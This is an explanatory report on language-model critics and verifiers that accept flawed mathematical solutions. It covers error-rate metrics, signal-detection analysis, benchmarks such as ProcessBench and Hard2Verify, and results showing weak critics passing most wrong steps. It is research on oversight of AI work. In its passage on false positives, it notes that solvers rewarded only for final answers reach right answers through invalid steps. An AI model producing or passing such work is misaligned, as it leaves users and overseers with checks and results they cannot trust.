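# Language-Model Critics and Verifiers That Accept Flawed Solutions

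## What a critic does and the two ways it can be wrong

A language-model critic is a language model that judges whether another model's work is correct. The work may be an answer to a mathematics problem, a proof, a computer program or a reading of a medical image. The model that produced it is the solver, which papers also call a generator or a policy. Other names for the critic are verifier, judge, grader and overseer. The critic receives the problem and the solution, then accepts the solution, rejects it or marks its incorrect steps.

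Developers use critics mainly because models produce work much faster than people can check it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes organizations that have one model audit another for this reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and a score determines which attempts the training reinforces. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that human experts cannot grade every attempt. Critics also help users choose the best solution when a solver writes a dozen for the same problem.

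### Checking with and without an answer key

A solution is easy to check when the problem has a short, known answer, because a program can compare the solution's final line with that answer. *OPV* (2025) calls these checkers outcome-based verifiers. Some are rule-based software, such as the Math-Verify library, and others are language models that only have to recognize equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2.

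Someone has to check the steps of a solution, because comparing its final answer with an answer key doesn't show whether the reasoning is valid. For example, a solver that simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets 1/4, which matches the key even though the step is invalid. Pandit and colleagues therefore treat a correct final answer as necessary but not sufficient for a correct solution. A proof has no short final answer to compare with a key.

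Reference-free checking means judging a solution without an answer key, a reference solution or a test suite (for a program, a set of inputs with known correct outputs). *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests critics this way. The critic sees an image, a question and a proposed answer, and the researchers use the correct answer only to score the critic afterwards. To measure a critic's errors, somebody must know the correct answers, usually human experts or the compilers of the problem set. In ordinary use there may be nobody who knows them, and a critic would be most useful in those cases.

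### Process reward models and generative critics

A process reward model is a model that developers train to give every step of a solution a numerical score. A threshold turns the score into a verdict: with a threshold of 0.5, a step that scores 0.7 passes and a step that scores 0.3 counts as an error. (An outcome reward model, its simpler relative, scores only the final answer.)

The meaning of a critic's score depends on its training labels. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes a common method in which a language model finishes the solution from a given step a fixed number of times, and the step is labelled correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. This saves the expense of human labels. But the resulting score reflects whether a step can still lead to the right answer, so the cancelled sixes would pass. Pandit and colleagues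 object that a step can lead to the right answer without being correct.

A generative critic writes out its reasoning about a solution in ordinary language before it gives a verdict. It can be a general-purpose chat model given instructions or a model trained for the task. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also distinguishes verifiers that output a number from verifiers that write a judgment, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the common label "LLM-as-a-judge" for the written kind. Writing has two advantages. The instructions can specify what counts as an error, for instance that an unproved claim counts even if it is true. The critic can also use more computation on a hard solution by writing more about it.

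The two kinds of critic also differ in how easily a user can make them stricter. With a process reward model, the user raises the threshold. A generative critic that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" has no threshold to raise. Its strictness depends on its training and the wording of its instructions, so a user who wants a stricter critic has to try another wording and measure again. Graded verdicts partly solve this problem. Cai and colleagues ask for one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and count the lower two as rejections. A more cautious user could also reject solutions judged "probably correct".

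### False acceptance and false rejection

A critic can pass wrong work, and it can fail correct work. Each mistake has its own rate, with its own denominator:

false acceptance rate = wrong solutions accepted ÷ all wrong solutions

false rejection rate = correct solutions rejected ÷ all correct solutions

detection rate = wrong solutions rejected ÷ all wrong solutions = 1 − false acceptance rate

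The same definitions apply to single steps. A hypothetical critic A rejects 80% of wrong solutions and 20% of correct ones, so its detection rate is 80% and both of its error rates are 20%. A second hypothetical critic, B, rejects only 2.6% of correct solutions, but it also rejects only 40% of wrong ones, so its false acceptance rate is 60%.

Papers name these quantities inconsistently. Pandit and colleagues treat correct work as the "positive" class, so their true positive rate is the share of correct work that the critic accepts, their true negative rate is the detection rate, and a false positive is a wrong solution that the critic accepts. Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive response because the critic is looking for faults, so a false alarm is the opposite mistake, a correct recommendation that the critic rejects. Other papers use clearer names. Cai and colleagues report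 correct and incorrect rejection rates, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses false-accept and false-reject rates for single items on a grading checklist.

The error rates also depend on what the critic has to judge. Pandit and colleagues ask critics to mark every step right or wrong, judge the whole solution, or name the first wrong step. They derive the verdict on the whole solution from the verdicts on its steps, rejecting the solution if any step is marked wrong. Under this rule, a critic that wrongly flags 2.6% of correct steps, each independently of the others, would reject about 23% of flawless ten-step solutions. The rule also gives a critic credit for rejecting a flawed solution even when the step it flagged was correct. Chen and colleagues address a related problem by recording which rejections name the actual fault.

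### Balanced accuracy and balanced F1

Two rates are awkward to rank critics by, so researchers often merge them into one number. Pandit and colleagues report two such numbers:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + share of correct work accepted) ÷ 2

balanced F1 = 2 × detection rate × share of correct work accepted ÷ (detection rate + share of correct work accepted)

Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the two success rates. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower rate. Critic A detects 80% of wrong work and accepts 80% of correct work, so it scores 0.80 on both measures. Critic B detects 40% of wrong work and accepts 97.4% of correct work, so its balanced accuracy is 0.69 and its balanced F1 is 0.57.

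A critic that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 0.50, and so does one that decides by coin toss. Balanced F1 separates them, with 0 for the first and 0.50 for the second, but it does not show which of the two rates is low. A critic that caught 97.4% of errors and accepted only 40% of correct work would have the same balanced F1 as critic B, 0.57.

The word "balanced" is meant to prevent confusion. ProcessBench, an earlier test of whether critics find the first error in a solution, reports the same quantity as "F1", a name that usually refers to a different formula.

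### Discriminability and the decision criterion

Critic B catches half as many errors as critic A, but it is not necessarily worse at recognizing them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as telling a faint tone from silence, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give one answer or the other.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the model. For a critic it goes like this. Every solution has, to the critic, some degree of apparent correctness, which one can picture as a point on a line. Correct solutions lie further to the right on average, but each group scatters around its average and the two groups overlap. The critic accepts whatever lies to the right of a cut-off. Discriminability, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The decision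 criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. In terms of the rates above:

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = ½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z(p) is the point that has a share p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A lower c means the critic accepts solutions more readily.

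For critic A, d' is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and c is 0. For critic B, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(2.6%) is −1.94, which gives a d' of 1.69 and a c of about −1.10. The two critics are almost equally able to tell correct work from wrong work, but their cut-offs differ. B's cut-off is 1.1 standard deviations below the midpoint, which is lower than the average wrong solution's score, so more than half of the wrong solutions pass.

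Raising B's cut-off would turn it into A, but the critic would then reject more correct work. If d' is zero, changing the cut-off doesn't help, because the critic rejects correct and wrong solutions at the same rate wherever the cut-off is set.

The sign of c also depends on which response a paper counts as "yes", which can mislead readers who compare papers. The formulas above come from Cai and colleagues, who count acceptance as "yes". Chen and colleagues count rejection as "yes", so in their work a more negative c means the critic rejects more readily, and critic B would have a c of +1.10. The value of d' is the same either way.

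The model also assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that yes/no verdicts alone cannot test this assumption, and that if it is false, moving the cut-off alone changes d'. Graded verdicts are more informative because each possible cut-off on the scale yields its own pair of rates. These pairs trace a curve, and the area under it measures discriminability without depending on any one cut-off. A smaller practical problem is that rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z. A standard correction adds half a case to each count and one to each total, so a critic that caught none of 40 errors enters the formula with a detection rate of 0.5/41, or 1.2%.

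### What an accepted solution is worth, and what plain accuracy hides

Someone who receives an accepted solution wants to know how likely it is to be correct. That depends on the solver as well as the critic. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the formula, which in the present terms reads:

share of accepted solutions that are correct = s × a ÷ [s × a + (1 − s) × f]

where s is the share of the solver's solutions that are correct, a is the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts, and f is the false acceptance rate. Statisticians call the result precision.

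Suppose a solver writes 100 solutions, 60 correct and 40 wrong. Critic A accepts 48 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones, so about 86% of what it accepts is correct. Critic B accepts about 58 of the correct ones and 24 of the wrong ones, so its figure is about 71%. Without a critic, the figure would be 60%.

*Odds Law* (2026) states the same formula in terms of odds. A critic's acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by a/f. For A the factor is 4, which raises the odds from 1.5:1 to 6:1. For B it is about 1.6. A single check can't raise the odds by more than this factor, however good or bad the solver is. This assumes that the critic's rates are the same for every solver, which need not be true.

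Suppose the solver improves, so that 90 solutions are correct and 10 are wrong. Critic A accepts 72 of the correct solutions and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, so its plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 80%. Critic B's is about 92%. By this measure B is clearly better, even though it accepts six of the ten wrong solutions and A accepts two.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
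| Detection rate | 80% | 40% |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 60% |
| False rejection rate | 20% | 2.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Discriminability, d' | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Decision criterion, c | 0 | −1.10 |
| 60 correct, 40 wrong: share of accepted solutions that are correct | 86% | 71% |
| 60 correct, 40 wrong: plain accuracy | 80% | 74% |
| 90 correct, 10 wrong: share of accepted solutions that are correct | 97% | 94% |
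| 90 correct, 10 wrong: plain accuracy | 80% | 92% |

The ranking reverses because plain accuracy weights each success rate by how common that kind of solution is. With 90 correct solutions in 100, nine tenths of the score depends on accepting correct work. A critic that accepted everything would score 90% and beat critic A. In this example, B overtakes A once about 70% of the solutions are correct. The usual F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of correct work accepted, has the same weakness. On the 90 correct and 10 wrong solutions, it is 0.95 for B and 0.88 for A.

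Looking only at a critic's rejections also does not show how well it finds errors. Cai and colleagues give the example of a critic that rejects only two answers. Both answers are wrong, so its rejections are all correct, but it may have missed nearly all the other errors.

On the 90 correct and 10 wrong solutions, A catches four more errors than B but also rejects about 16 more correct solutions. Whether A is the better choice depends on how much harm an accepted error does. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so when most solutions are correct, a critic can score high while accepting most of the errors.

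## How researchers test whether critics find errors

Researchers test critics by choosing problems, collecting solutions, labeling them, setting the critic a task and scoring its verdicts. How they do each step affects the false acceptance rate they measure, so a critic that rarely accepts flawed solutions on one test set can often accept them on another.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in detail how they designed *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, the critic has to find the first wrong step or conclude that there isn't one. The critics they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but researchers were still using the test and its scoring rule in 2026.

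### Problems and solutions

The problems come from four public collections. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, MATH has competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH go up to Olympiad level. GPT-4o found the first error in 70% of the wrong GSM8K solutions but only 45% of the wrong Omni-MATH ones, so a test set of easy problems will tend to give a lower false acceptance rate.

Zheng and colleagues used solutions written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. For each collection, they took equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. This balance does not directly affect a false acceptance rate, which is calculated only from wrong solutions. The choice of solver can affect that rate, because a critic may catch a small model's errors but miss a strong model's. Hard2Verify contains solutions by stronger models such as GPT-5, and DeltaBench contains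 long chains of reasoning.

Solvers also break their work into steps inconsistently, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide every solution again. Naming the first wrong step is easier for a critic when a solution has five long steps than when it has fifteen short ones.

### Natural and inserted errors

ProcessBench uses natural errors, which the solvers made themselves. Other researchers take correct work and have a language model insert a mistake. This is cheaper because they don't have to pay experts to find the error. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Beyond Imitation* to test systems that review scientific papers. They altered 257 published AI papers to produce 1,164 versions, each with one inserted contradiction. The review systems caught a smaller share of the contradictions that were further from a paper's main claims. Test builders can therefore raise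 or lower the measured false acceptance rate by choosing where to put the errors.

Inserted errors can be easier to notice than natural ones. A solver that makes a natural error usually continues from the wrong result, so the rest of the solution agrees with it. The text around an inserted error may still fit the correct version. Human raters who read a sample of 50 inserted contradictions judged that 34% did not flow from the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written.

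Models also tend to insert a narrow range of errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), another test on scientific papers, models sometimes inserted superficial or stylistic errors until the researchers rewrote the instructions. Tang, Li and colleagues found in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) that inserted mathematical errors were mostly basic arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), faulty conditions and boundaries accounted for 68% of a model's wrong programs. Students' errors were more varied, and 28% of their programs were classed as "other". Human annotators still took 84% of the model's programs for human work, so a set of errors can be unrepresentative even if each one looks natural.

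In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognize and correct inserted errors. The skill carried over poorly to the models' own errors, even when the inserted ones covered them well. All this suggests that tests with inserted errors make critics look better than they are on natural ones, but it does not show by how much. Measuring that would require testing the same critics on both kinds of error, matched for subject and difficulty.

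### Labels on steps and labels from the final answer

Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise. Three of them read each solution alongside a reference solution and marked the first wrong step. If they disagreed, up to two more joined. The team dropped a solution if no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions. Among those it kept, the first three annotators had agreed on 96% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 48% of the wrong Omni-MATH ones. The dropped solutions probably include many errors that are hard to see. If so, leaving them out makes the measured false acceptance rate too low.

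A solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Labeling solutions by their final answers would take much less work than checking each step, but it would count such solutions as correct. Among ProcessBench solutions with a right final answer, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

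Annotators found errors in 259 of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers. Final-answer labels would count all 259 as correct. A critic that accepted every solution with a correct final answer and rejected all others would therefore have a false acceptance rate of zero under final-answer labels. Its rate under the annotators' labels would be 34%, because it would accept 259 of the 759 flawed solutions. A perfect critic would reject those 259, so its false rejection rate under final-answer labels would be 52%.

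In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied flawed solutions that reach the right answer, which they call "false positives" because the answer key accepts them. Human annotators checked for missing steps, invalid logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, but could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. In one example, the solver calculates ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but still ends with the right answer.

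Wang and colleagues tested two small mathematics models on 90 problems from AIME, an American competition. For each problem, a reward model chose the best of 256 solutions. One mathematics model got 25 answers right, but 4 of those solutions (16%) had flawed reasoning. The other got 27 right, and 7 of those solutions (26%) were flawed. It had been trained with rewards for the final answer alone, which the researchers suggest may explain its higher rate, but the difference is only three solutions. They also found that flawed reasoning behind right answers was more common on harder problems, and that most of the flaws were logical errors.

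DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a larger model that reasons at length before it answers, did much better. Annotators found errors in 2 of its 69 solutions that reached the right answer. That figure may be too low, because many of the model's final write-ups left out details the annotators needed to check the reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) reports flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of right-answer solutions across various models. These figures differ partly because researchers use different standards to separate flaws from harmless slips.

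### The critic's task and the scoring rule

Critics tested on ProcessBench have to find only the first error, because later steps are hard to label. If a solver calculates x = 2 when x is 3, the next line may apply valid algebra to the wrong number. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels every step after the first error as wrong, but acknowledges that this may not match how reasoning works. With such labels, accepting the valid algebra raises a critic's false acceptance rate for steps.

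The ProcessBench score works like balanced F1, except that a critic gets credit for rejecting a wrong solution only if it names the first wrong step. Suppose a critic sees 100 wrong solutions, correctly names the first wrong step in 45, names a different step in 30 and accepts 25. It scores 45% on wrong solutions, but its false acceptance rate is 25% rather than 55%, because it still rejected the 30 solutions where it named a different step.

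A critic can reject many more wrong solutions than it correctly diagnoses. Llama-3-8B named the first error in 42.5% of the wrong GSM8K solutions, but it also rejected 92% of the correct ones. Since it rejected nearly everything, it very likely rejected most of the other 57.5% of the wrong solutions too, but named the wrong step.

When a critic writes a free-form review, researchers need a way to judge whether the review names the error. Teo and colleagues used another language model, o3, as the judge. When a review system had found the contradiction, o3 marked it as found 86.8% of the time. At that rate, a system that caught 60% of the errors would score about 52%, and its measured false acceptance rate would be about 8 points too high.

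### What critics scored on ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues tested process reward models and general language models prompted to act as generative critics. The table gives some of their results in percent, with F1 averaged over all four collections.

| Critic | GSM8K: first error named | GSM8K: correct work accepted | Omni-MATH: first error named | Omni-MATH: correct work accepted | Average F1 |
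|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 32.4 | 91.7 | 14.2 | 73.0 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 61.8 | 82.9 | 14.0 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (process reward model) | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (prompted) | 62.8 | 96.9 | 36.6 | 90.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 70.0 | 91.2 | 45.2 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
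| QwQ-32B-Preview (prompted) | 81.6 | 95.3 | 55.7 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini (prompted) | 88.9 | 97.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 | 87.9 |

The process reward models did worse than the best prompted critics, and most of their scores fell more on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training labels that depend on whether a step can still lead to the right answer. Their own process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, was trained on human labels and did better. It scored 14 points higher than Skywork-PRM-7B, which also builds on a Qwen2.5-Math model.

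Zheng and colleagues compared the prompted critics unevenly, using the majority vote of eight answers from each open model but a single answer each from GPT-4o and o1-mini. They call QwQ-32B-Preview competitive with GPT-4o on that basis. When they used a single answer from QwQ, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, its average F1 fell from 71.5 to 49.1, well below GPT-4o's 61.9.

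For the Skywork models, Zheng and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K. With a threshold chosen for OlympiadBench, Skywork-PRM-7B would have accepted 48% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions instead of 32%, while finding about as many errors.

Later papers make this choice differently. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) sets thresholds on MATH, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) chooses the threshold and the method of calculating step scores separately for each model. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) scores each step by itself instead of together with everything before it, which gives the same models a higher F1. PRMBench, another test for process reward models, uses a different final score, which *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes as the ordinary average of two F1 scores. A difference of a few points between papers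 may therefore come entirely from how they score the critics.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that critics still have more trouble detecting errors in ProcessBench than recognizing correct solutions. But strong critics have little room left to improve on this test, since o1-mini had already scored 87.9 in 2024. *LSR-Ben* (2026) applies the same scoring rule to logic and science problems, with GPT-5.5 among the critics.

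### The right step for the wrong reason

A critic can correctly identify the first wrong step even when its analysis of the error is wrong. Tang and colleagues describe a critic that checked a solution to a graph theory problem about counting handshakes. The critic marked step 2 as wrong, as the human annotators had, which would earn full credit on ProcessBench. But its graph theory reasoning was wrong, and its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes when the right answer is 12. In two similar cases, involving problems about perpendicular medians and a geometric series, critics correctly identified the wrong step but then made mistakes of their own.

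Tang and colleagues therefore made the test stricter by also requiring the critic to write a correction that leads to a valid solution. But they allowed the critic to be one step off in locating the error, because an error often spans two neighbouring steps and annotators could reasonably mark either. On this version, o1-mini had an F1 of 88.0 on GSM8K, not far below the 93.2 that Zheng and colleagues measured. On Omni-MATH, its F1 was 38.6, compared with the 82.4 that Zheng and colleagues measured.

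The stricter test measures problem-solving as well as error detection, because a critic that sees that a proof divides by zero but can't repair it would fail. The lower score on Omni-MATH therefore doesn't show that most of o1-mini's successes were lucky, and it is little help in estimating how many wrong solutions o1-mini accepted.

### Mistakes in the labels

Human labels can also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues warn that ProcessBench may contain inaccurate error locations, particularly for Olympiad problems. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined the problem on IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded solutions to Olympiad-level proof problems. They counted only proofs with the full 7 points as correct, so a critic that accepts a nearly perfect proof adds to the false acceptance rate.

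Each critic checked all or part of a proof several times and rejected it if any check reported a flaw. Huang and colleagues then reviewed cases in which a critic had rejected a proof that had received full marks. They call these cases false negatives, which this report calls false rejections.

Of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 10 rejections, 8 pointed to a critical error that the graders had missed. Of GPT-5's 20, 9 did so, and another 9 pointed to typos or easily fixed errors. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, found one critical error in 20 cases, and 18 of its objections were groundless. The samples are small, and the reviewers were judging their own method, but the results suggest that labelling mistakes can account for most of a strong critic's measured false rejections, while most of a weak critic's are real.

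The same mistakes distort the false acceptance rate. A flawed proof with full marks counts as correct, so a critic that accepts it is scored as right. Critics may well have trouble finding the errors that human graders overlooked, which would make the measured false acceptance rate too low. Huang and colleagues reviewed only proofs that a critic had rejected, so they would have missed flawed proofs that both the graders and the critics accepted.

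## Weaker critics pass almost every step

By the end of 2024, the strongest critics had little room to improve on ProcessBench, whose solutions all came from open models. Pandit and colleagues released Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test critics on harder problems attempted by stronger models. They tested 23 generative critics and six process reward models. The weaker generative critics accepted nearly every step, whether it was right or wrong.

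### Problems, solutions and marking

The 80 problems come from Olympiad-level contests and problem lists that became public between July 2024 and July 2025. Nearly half were candidates for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Most ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a critic can't pass the test by remembering a final answer from its training data.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution to every problem, without web access or code. Pandit and colleagues discarded unusable outputs and solutions with only a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions. Mathematically trained annotators marked all 1,860 steps, judging 1,080 correct and 780 wrong. They had the official solutions and could use mathematical software and language models. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63. The published rates imply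 that only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote four of those.

Annotators marked a step wrong if it depended on an earlier error, even if the step was valid in itself. Flawed solutions therefore contain about five wrong steps on average, and a critic that overlooks one early mistake can lose credit for all the steps that depend on it. Annotators also marked a step wrong if it made an unfounded leap or applied a theorem whose conditions were not met. When a proof left out a whole case, they marked the proof's last step wrong, since there was no sentence for the missing case.

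### Detection falls while acceptance stays high

The generative critics wrote out their reasoning, then answered yes or no for each step. The table gives step-level error rates for 11 of them. The last two columns show discriminability (d') and the decision criterion (c), calculated from those rates. A critic with a lower c accepts steps more readily.

| Critic | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced F1 | d' | c |
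|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.7% | 85.8 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% | 83.1 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.7% | 5.2% | 78.7 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| o3 | 37.7% | 4.9% | 75.3 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 42.7% | 6.9% | 70.9 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| o4-mini | 47.7% | 2.5% | 68.1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% | 60.4 | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 63.5% | 3.0% | 53.1 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
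| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 1.8% | 24.7 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.8% | 15.6% | 22.8 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 89.9% | 1.6% | 18.4 | 0.9 | −1.7 |

GPT-5 detects 79% of wrong steps and accepts 94% of correct ones, while Llama-3.3-70B detects 10% and accepts 98%. Strong and weak critics therefore differ almost entirely in how they treat wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues note that the critics' ranking roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that a critic may need a certain level of that ability to check such work.

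Huang and colleagues found much the same when critics judged whole proofs from Hard2Verify and two other sets. Strong and weak models accepted similar shares of the correct proofs, but their detection rates differed widely.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an exception to the pattern. It rejected 15.6% of correct steps and only 13.2% of wrong ones, so its rejections did not help identify wrong steps.

The step rates exaggerate how many flawed solutions the critics accept, because one missed error can spoil several steps, but the exaggeration is small for the weakest critics. If a single flagged step is enough to reject a solution, Llama-3.3-70B still accepted 84% of the flawed solutions and GPT-4.1 accepted 80%. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 41%. GPT-5 accepted only 6%, though it also rejected six of the 42 correct solutions.

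Critics did worse when they had to name the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench. Llama-3.3-70B named it in two of 158 flawed solutions, and its balanced F1 was 2.5, compared with 58.0 on ProcessBench itself. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench.

These two low scores have different causes. Llama-3.3-70B accepted nearly everything. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged at least one step in 78% of the flawed solutions, but the first step it flagged was the first wrong one in only 28%. It also rejected 44% of the correct solutions. Its fall from 78.3 to 37.3 shows that it located errors poorly on this test, but is weak evidence of how many flawed solutions it would accept.

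### Two gaps that a critic accepted

Pandit and colleagues read some verdicts by Seed-OSS-36B, an open ByteDance model, and found that it repeatedly accepted claims with incomplete support.

In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomial expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere and matched their coefficients. The annotators marked the step wrong because polynomials that are equal at one point can still have different coefficients. For example, x + 1 and 2x are both 2 when x is 1. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step, and its written reasoning didn't mention the generalization from one point.

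In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 had to handle every number α that is not an even integer. It wrote α as a whole number m plus a fraction β, then considered only odd m with β of at least 2/3. The annotators pointed out that it had ignored even m with β between 0 and 1/3, so the argument doesn't cover numbers such as 2.2. They also objected that it used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which concerns how evenly the fractional parts of an irrational number's multiples are spread, without specifying the estimate it needed. Seed-OSS-36B accepted this step too.

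Each line of these steps can look reasonable on its own. To find the fault, a critic has to identify what a complete argument would need, then check whether the solver supplied it.

### Critics against solvers

The three solvers also critiqued their own and each other's solutions. Each cell below gives the false acceptance rate for steps, followed by the false rejection rate.

| Critic | Solver: Claude Sonnet 4 | Solver: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Solver: GPT-5 |
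|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.3% / 4.1% | 75.1% / 1.1% | 74.9% / 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.5% / 12.4% | 25.4% / 7.1% | 21.6% / 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 19.5% / 5.7% | 26.0% / 7.9% | 20.6% / 3.8% |

All three critics caught the largest share of errors in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. When GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro was the critic, that share varied by at most seven percentage points across solvers. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 38% of its own wrong steps but about 75% of those by the two stronger models, so its overall acceptance rate of 56% is a poor estimate for either case.

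The critics showed no general tendency to accept their own wrong steps more often than other models'. GPT-5 accepted a smaller share of its own wrong steps than of Gemini's, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted its own least often. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own wrong steps most often, but GPT-5 had the same difficulty rejecting them.

### Longer reasoning and majority votes

Three critics judged steps better when set to reason longer before answering. Between the shortest and longest settings, balanced F1 for steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B, from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B, and from 76.3 to 85.8 for GPT-5. For both gpt-oss models, most of the gain came between the medium and longest settings.

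Pandit and colleagues also tried to get the same improvement from many short checks. They had gpt-oss-20B run 32 short checks of every solution, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random, and took the majority verdict on each step. The score stayed close to that of a single short check, however many they drew. They argue that checking is sequential, because each step depends on the ones before it, and that several quick checks can't replace a careful one.

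Probability also explains part of this. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of catching a particular error, independently of the others. A majority of 15 checks will then catch it only about 5% of the time. If each check has a 70% chance instead, a majority will catch the error about 95% of the time. Voting therefore makes the critic more consistent, but it loses some detections while gaining others. Huang and colleagues found that majority votes barely changed the results on IMO-GradingBench, whereas rejecting a proof after any single objection caught steadily more errors as they added checks.

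### Checking compared with writing

Pandit and colleagues asked whether the three solvers were better at checking their own steps than at writing them correctly. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the solver got right with the share it later judged correctly. The share judged correctly was higher on all but a few problems. Rough estimates from the rates in the table above and the number of steps show that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about 53% of its steps correctly and judged about 80% of them correctly. For GPT-5, the figures are about 63% and 90%.

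They find this encouraging because critics may not need to be as capable as the solvers they check. But the comparison is less favourable to critics than it looks, because it uses plain accuracy. A critic that accepted every step would match the solver's accuracy without checking anything. To do better, a critic only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. The strict marking also helps critics, because one that finds an early error can mark everything built on it as wrong.

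The comparison also covers only models that check themselves. The optimistic conclusion depends on how well a weaker critic checks a stronger solver, and in that setting Claude Sonnet 4 missed three quarters of the wrong steps.

### Leniency or inability

A high false acceptance rate can arise in two ways. A lenient critic detects signs that a step is wrong but accepts it anyway, perhaps because it treats the problem as minor. Other critics accept the step because they cannot detect the error. Stricter instructions could help a lenient critic, but they would make a critic that cannot detect the error reject more correct steps as well as more flawed ones.

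The values of d' and c in the first table suggest that both contribute. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini have almost the same discriminability, but o4-mini accepts more than twice as many wrong steps because it is less strict. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can't tell wrong steps from correct ones at all, and changing its strictness would not fix that.

Most critics fail partly because they are lenient and partly because they cannot tell wrong steps from correct ones. If Llama-3.3-70B were strict enough to reject 5.7% of correct steps, as GPT-5 does, it would detect about 24% of wrong steps instead of 10% under the signal detection model. Most of its gap with GPT-5, which detects 79%, would remain. At the same strictness, Claude Sonnet 4 would go from 44% to about 59%, closing somewhat less than half of its gap. This suggests that inability explains most of the failure of the weakest critics, and that leniency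 matters more for critics in the middle of the range.

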